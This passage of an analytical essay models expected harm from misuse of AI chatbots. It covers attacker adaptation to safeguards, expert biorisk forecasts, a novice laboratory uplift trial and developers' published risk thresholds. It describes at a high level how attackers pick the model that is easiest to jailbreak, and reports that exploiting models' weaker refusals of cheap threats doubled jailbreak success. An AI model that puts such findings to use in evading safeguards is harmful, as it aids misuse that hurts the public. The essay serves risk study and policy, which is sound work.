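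The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) made a similar criticism of a real assessment, the department's 2006 ranking of 28 biological agents by risk, which used probabilities from dozens of experts. Five members of the council's committee explain in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) that the experts had estimated the chance of terrorists choosing a certain target or pathogen the way one would estimate the chance of an earthquake.

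They argue that such a method would have made the risk of the 11 September 2001 attacks look insignificant, because it would have multiplied small probabilities for the choice of target and weapon. This example is weaker than it seems, because the risks of thousands of individually improbable plots can still add up to a large total. The more serious problem is that the probabilities change when the defences change. Unlike an earthquake, a terrorist may switch to another target if guards make the first one harder to attack.

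Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give an example in which the standard analysis recommends the wrong defence. An attacker can choose plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, cutting the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000. The standard analysis recommends protecting heavily against plan B because that plan looks better for the attacker.

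Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether plan B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, and the attacker uses it. Otherwise the attacker turns to plan A, which succeeds 30% of the time. The expected deaths are

protecting heavily against B: 0.6 × 100,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 1,000,000 = 180,000

protecting lightly against both: (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3) × 200,000 = 144,000

The standard analysis leads to the worse defence because it leaves out what the attacker can learn before choosing. This problem is especially serious with AI models, because an attacker can find out which chatbots will help just by trying them.

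Published estimates can also influence which model attackers choose. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who attempts whichever attack the defender's own analysis ranks as most likely to succeed, which makes the ranking self-fulfilling. Attackers could similarly use a public table of jailbreak costs to find the model that is cheapest to jailbreak, although the table also puts pressure on that model's developer to fix the weakness.

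Newer models of AI risk have the same problem. The cyberattack models of Murray and colleagues treat their inputs as independent, but very profitable attacks would attract more criminals, and companies that lost a lot of money would improve their defences. Ignoring the first effect makes the product of the inputs too low, and ignoring the second makes it too high. Modelling these links would require experts to estimate more numbers, and poor estimates could make the result less accurate.

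Defenders of the standard approach accept part of this criticism. In *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) acknowledge that terrorists may adapt to defences and suggest game theory as one of several additional tools. According to Brown and Cox, Ezell and colleagues still consider expected consequences a useful first-order indicator of risk.

### Making attackers' choices part of the calculation

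An analyst can address this objection and still use expected harm by calculating attackers' choices from the safeguards instead of fixing them in advance. Cox recommends two-level models, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then picks the defence for which that response does the least damage. Parnell and colleagues describe three broadly similar techniques that calculate terrorists' choices instead of asking experts to supply them.

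A small version for AI models needs one extra rule. Each attacker has time to try only one model and picks the one with the highest J × s, the chance of a useful result. The strict model again has an uplift of 1% and the lax one 0.2%. The last column shows what an analyst would predict after observing that all attackers currently use the lax model and assuming they always will.

| J on strict model | J on lax model | Attackers choose | Added harm a year | Predicted with fixed choices |
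|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | lax | $600 million | $600 million |
| 1% | 60% | lax | $600 million | $600 million |
| 2% | 30% | lax | $300 million | $300 million |
| 2% | 5% | strict | $100 million | $50 million |
| 100% | 60% | strict | $5 billion | $600 million |

Assuming that attackers' choices are fixed works well for the first three cases, where the safeguards change too little to make anyone switch, but it fails badly in the last one. There, removing the strict model's safeguards would make all 50 attackers switch to it, and the harm would rise more than eightfold. The analyst would predict no harm from removing them, because nobody misuses the strict model at first. A lack of observed misuse can therefore mean that a safeguard is working.

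Once the lax model's J falls below 10%, the strict model becomes the attackers' better option, so only improving the strict model reduces the harm further.

The number of attackers can also depend on the safeguards, as in the section on giving up. If halving the attackers' best chance also halves the number who begin, lowering J on the lax model from 60% to 30% cuts the harm by three quarters, from $600 million to $150 million.

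Real attackers don't know J or s, and some will use whichever chatbot they already have. An analyst who is unsure how attackers choose can follow the robust approach that Brown and Cox recommend and pick the defence with the smallest worst-case loss across the attackers' plausible choices. Suppose J is 2% on the strict model and 60% on the lax one, and a regulator can halve it on only one of them without knowing which the attackers will use. The worst case is $600 million a year if the regulator improves the strict model and $300 million if it improves the lax one, so it should improve the lax one.

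Such a model can easily become too elaborate. The National Research Council also criticised the 2006 assessment for using models far more detailed than the available data could support. A game between developers and attackers with dozens of guessed payoffs would have the same fault. The table needs only one assumption about behaviour, and an analyst can remove it to see how much the answer changes.

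## Where the numbers come from and how uncertain they are

Most of the dollar figures so far depend on invented values for the number of attackers, the uplift and the harm per success, and solid data exist for hardly any of these. Red teams can measure p fairly well once they agree on a scoring rule, although a test with no successes gives only an upper limit. J also depends on how long attackers keep trying, which testers have to guess. Nobody has counted A, because people who begin a campaign have good reason to hide it. Past losses are some guide to D for ordinary cybercrime, but a poor one for a catastrophe that has never happened. Researchers can measure part of s in a laboratory and have run one large trial.

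Forecasters can avoid these separate factors by estimating the overall risk directly.

### Forecasts of the overall risk

The largest survey of this kind is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. In 2025 the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how their answers would change under various conditions.

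| Condition | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards in place | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row go beyond any one developer's product. AI companies would have to keep their most capable models closed and protect them against jailbreaks, and companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA would have to screen their customers and orders. Together these measures remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI adds, or almost 90%.

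Not all of that is due to jailbreak resistance. Screening also stops attackers who never use a chatbot, so it should push the baseline risk below 0.3%. If screening alone lowered the baseline to 0.2%, AI would still add 0.2 points with the safeguards in place, twice the increase implied by the table.

The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the best team on the second row's virology test by April 2025. Most participants had not expected this until after 2030. When the institute later put a similar question to 77 people, their median was still 0.3%, rather than the 1.5% that the experts' earlier answers might suggest for today. Perhaps the 77 had not heard about o3, or perhaps they thought a test score mattered less than the first group did.

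*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes this later survey, in which opinions differed widely. A quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter at 1% or more. For an epidemic that kills exactly 100,000 people, those figures mean 5 and 1,000 expected deaths a year. The question also covered accidents, such as laboratory leaks, so only part of the 0.3% comes from attackers. In the summary of his report, Righetti concludes that sufficiently capable AI might raise the yearly risk of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist from 0.1% to 0.6%.

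Events are unlikely to settle the disagreement soon, because a decade without such an epidemic is likely under both estimates. The chance is 86% at a yearly risk of 1.5% and 97% at 0.3%.

### What a laboratory trial found about uplift

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 76 participants could use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. All participants received safety training but no instruction in technique, and attempted laboratory tasks that model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial comes close to measuring the effect of AI help when J is 100%.

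Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so the observed uplift was −1.4 percentage points. Nine successes are far too few to show whether AI helped. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI is 6.6%, the rate with AI could be between 1.6% and 17%, and the uplift between −5 and +11 percentage points. That range includes both zero and the 1% in the running example.

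Hong and colleagues planned their trial around success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 7.6%, a trial would need roughly 20,000 participants.

The less demanding measures suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. At 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the AI group got that far. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

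A 1.4-fold gain on each of five independent tasks would multiply to a gain of about 5.4-fold for the whole sequence. There is no sign of such compounding in the trial, since the estimated gain for the three core tasks together was only about 1.3-fold in the same analysis.

Even a precise result from the trial would not equal s, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks. If someone who could do the laboratory work had a one-in-ten chance of overcoming every other obstacle, an uplift of 11 percentage points in laboratory success, the highest compatible with the trial, would raise the chance of a completed attack by only about one point.

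The trial could also understate the danger for other reasons. A real attacker could work for longer than eight weeks and might be better at questioning a model, since many participants made little use of theirs. The trial used models from mid-2025, and GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier models.

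### From laboratory skill to outbreaks

The 77 people in the later survey were 30 generalists with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Before the trial's results were known, their median forecast was that 12% of participants would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The virologists made the least accurate forecasts, at 30% and 40%. Most participants in the earlier survey had expected AI to match virologists on a test years later than it did. Experts may therefore underestimate how well models do on tests and overestimate how much novices can do with their help.

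After learning the results, most respondents kept or lowered their outbreak forecasts, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked respondents what they would forecast if a future trial found a large uplift, with 25% of participants succeeding with AI and 5% without. The median outbreak forecast would then rise from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold gain in laboratory success would slightly more than double the forecast risk.

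A simple model can explain why the risk rises less than the skill. Let w be the share of the original risk that grows in proportion to novices' laboratory success, while the rest comes from accidents and from people who already have the skills. A fivefold gain multiplies the total by

(1 − w) + 5w = 1 + 4w

Setting this equal to 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, gives w ≈ 0.33. Parry and colleagues also report a forecast of 1.3% for a trial in which half of the participants succeed, which is ten times the original success rate. That requires 1 + 9w = 4.3, which gives w ≈ 0.37. By both estimates, about a third of the risk depends on novices' skill.

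The one-third figure may already include some protection from safeguards. If respondents assumed that only half of would-be attackers could get past safeguards, the same forecasts would imply that novices' skill matters for two-thirds of the risk. The survey cannot separate J from w, so a developer who multiplied these forecasts by its own J could count the same safeguards twice.

Respondents' median forecast for the AI group is 7% for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030, so they do not expect a fivefold gain soon.

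### Which answers matter

An average success rate gives equal weight to a request for help with vandalism and one for help with mass murder. Some tests sort requests by severity, but this ignores how likely anyone is to carry out the threat. In *Expected Harm*, Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026) propose a metric that multiplies a jailbreak's severity by its "execution likelihood", the probability that the threat becomes real once the model has answered. They estimate this probability from the cost of carrying out the threat, treating costlier threats as less likely.

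Chen and colleagues find that models refuse more firmly when a threat is costly and unlikely and give in more often when it is low-cost and likely, which is backwards by this metric. Exploiting this pattern raised the success rate of existing jailbreaks by up to a factor of two. In the models' internal states, they found a representation of severity but no distinguishable representation of cost, and this absence would explain the pattern.

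Whether the pattern is a mistake depends on how one measures severity and likelihood. Here is an invented comparison:

| | Costly threat | Cheap threat |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, p | 2% | 20% |
| Chance of completion with the model's help | 0.01% | 10% |
| Chance of completion without it | almost 0 | 9.9% |
| Severity on a five-point scale | 5 | 3 |
| Damage if completed | $10 billion | $1 million |

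Multiplying p by the chance of completion and the severity score makes the less damaging threat 6,000 times as important as the other, because a five-point scale cannot represent the ten-thousandfold difference in damage between them. With dollars in place of scores, each attempt carries $20,000 of expected damage for both threats.

The dollar calculation still counts attacks that would have succeeded without help, because execution likelihood, as Chen and colleagues define it, corresponds to b + s, the attacker's total chance of success with help. If we count only the uplift, the cheap threat adds just $200 per attempt, while the costly one still adds $20,000. On these numbers, it is sensible to refuse the costly threat more firmly. But cheap threats probably attract more people, and if people attempted the cheap one a hundred times as often, the two would add the same total harm.

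### Multiplying uncertain factors

The usual way to combine such uncertain inputs is to give each one a range instead of a single value. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how the research organisation SaferAI does this. SaferAI splits a scenario into much the same factors as the four-factor product, with a separate probability for each step of an attack. Experts estimate these numbers for a world with little or no AI, then estimate how they would change if a model reached a certain benchmark score. For each number, an expert gives a most likely value and a confidence interval. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws one value from each range and multiplies them, repeating this many times.

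The result is a probability distribution of possible losses, which an analyst can use to find, for example, the probability that yearly damage exceeds $1 billion. Few experts know both AI and a particular threat, so SaferAI is also exploring language models as estimators, after checking them against human experts.

A simple case needs no computer. Take J as known, and let A, s and D each be uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction, so that a 90% interval runs from a tenth of the median to ten times the median. Assume that the three errors are independent and that each factor is lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. On a bell curve, 5% of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the middle. The standard deviation σ of each logarithm therefore satisfies

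1.645σ = ln 10 ≈ 2.303

so σ ≈ 1.40 and σ² ≈ 1.96. Multiplying factors adds their logarithms, and for independent factors the values of σ² add too, giving 5.88 for the product. The mean of a lognormal quantity is its median times e^(σ²/2), so here

mean / median = e^(5.88/2) ≈ 19

| Uncertain factors | 90% interval, as multiples of the median | Mean, as a multiple of the median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/10 to 10 | 2.7 |
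| 2 | 1/26 to 26 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 1/54 to 54 | 19 |

All three factors are rarely at their high ends at once, so the high end of the combined interval is less than 1,000 times the median, the figure given by multiplying the three high ends together.

The greater danger for a risk estimate is mistaking the median for the mean. With J at 1%, the running example has a median of $50 million a year and a mean of about $945 million. The true value has an 11% chance of being above the mean, and the worst 1% of possibilities contribute more than half of the mean. Since expected harm is a mean, an analyst who uses the best guess for every factor and reports $50 million understates expected harm by a factor of 19.

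Using the "most likely" values would be far worse. Each of these lognormal curves peaks at about a seventh of its median, so the product of the three peak values is about 1/360 of the median product and less than 1/6,000 of the mean. Simulating the whole distribution, as SaferAI does, avoids this error.

The factor of 19 between the mean and the median depends only moderately on the lognormal shape. If each input's logarithm is instead uniformly distributed with the same 90% interval, the mean is still about 16 times the median. Correlated errors matter much more. An expert who overestimates the number of attackers may also overestimate uplift and damage. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of logarithms, the mean rises to about 360 times the median.

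Better data on one factor reduces the overall uncertainty but leaves much of it in place. If a very large trial narrowed the uncertainty in s from a factor of ten to a factor of two, the mean would fall from 19 times the median to about 8 times, and the 90% interval would still run from 1/28 of the median to 28 times the median.

*Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post about SaferAI's approach, argues for estimating the factors despite these problems, because asking experts only for the total would lose the explanation of where the risk comes from. With explicit factors, two experts whose totals differ 200-fold can find out whether they disagree about the number of attackers or about uplift, and then look for evidence on that point.

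Murray and colleagues add that a numerical forecast is much easier to prove wrong than a warning of "significant" harm. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses show no such rise, someone can correct the model. This check works for cybercrime, which causes losses every year, but not for an epidemic that may not happen in a century.

### Why comparisons are easier than limits

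Much of this uncertainty disappears when a developer compares the same product before and after a change in its safeguards. If only J changes, A, s and D cancel out, as in the epidemic estimates earlier, so halving J halves the harm in every simulation draw.

| | J = 1% | J = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Median harm a year | $50 million | $25 million |
| Mean harm a year | $945 million | $470 million |
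| 90% interval | $0.9 million to $2.7 billion | $0.5 million to $1.3 billion |
| Chance that the harm exceeds $1 billion a year | 11% | 6% |

Whether a model meets a fixed limit on expected harm can depend on how the regulator treats uncertainty. If the limit were $1 billion of added expected harm a year, the model with a J of 1% would pass easily on its median, pass narrowly on its mean, and fail if the regulator required 95% confidence. So the developer and the regulator could agree on every input and still disagree about whether the model was safe enough.

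The cancellation is only partial when attackers differ. In the earlier example with 1,000 novices and five skilled attackers, halving p removes half of the harm from novices and 31% of the harm from skilled attackers. Even without knowing the size or uplift of either group, an analyst could conclude that total harm falls by between 31% and 50%. Estimates of A and s can only narrow that range.

If better safeguards also deter some attackers, the analyst needs to know by what fraction A falls, but not A itself.

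Errors in J can also cancel, although less reliably. If an evaluator misses half of the harmful answers both before and after the change, the ratio of the two success rates is still correct. The ratio of the harms is also correct in the proportional range, but not near saturation, where the effect of halving p depends on the true size of np.

### Limits that developers have published

US aviation rules set an absolute limit on the rate of failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely. Murray and colleagues note that such failures must occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flight. xAI and OpenAI have also published numbers, but these do not limit the probability of a catastrophe.

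xAI's framework, updated on 30 December 2025, allows deployment only if a model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry (xAI, 2025). This is a limit on p. If every attempt has a 5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 60 attempts has a J of 95%. If the model always answers the same 5% of questions and always refuses the rest, J for a single question stays at 5%. For a model that only just misses the target, the added expected harm in the running example could therefore be anywhere from $250 million to about $4.8 billion a year.

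The target no longer appears in xAI's current framework, which took effect on 30 June 2026. xAI (2026) commits to releasing a model only if it determines that the risks are "acceptable", with a margin of safety, but gives no figure for acceptable risk. The company was still measuring the old quantity in April, when its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) gave the model's response rate to harmful queries and reported that it refuses almost all of them in chat, even under attack.

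The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a threshold for the size of the harm. It counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. That version still applies. OpenAI used it on 1 September 2026 to place Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity, two weeks after Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version was on the way.

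OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published on 28 May 2026 to meet legal requirements, sets a much lower bar than its older framework. The newer document covers the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. OpenAI (2026) says that the older framework remains the foundation for how it handles the most serious risks. The $10 billion attack in the running example could count under the newer document, but it falls far short of the older one's dollar figure.

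Both definitions describe a value of D but set no maximum probability. For a $200 billion loss, a one-in-10,000 yearly chance means $20 million of expected harm a year, while a one-in-100 chance means $2 billion. OpenAI's newer framework instead sorts models into tiers by what they can do, such as giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The company then judges whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable.

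A developer could turn a limit on expected harm into a maximum J by dividing the limit by A × s × D. In the running example, A × s × D is $5 billion, so a limit of $100 million a year allows a J of up to 2%. If the $5 billion is uncertain by a factor of 54 in each direction, the maximum J could be as low as 0.04%, or the model might meet the limit with no safeguards.
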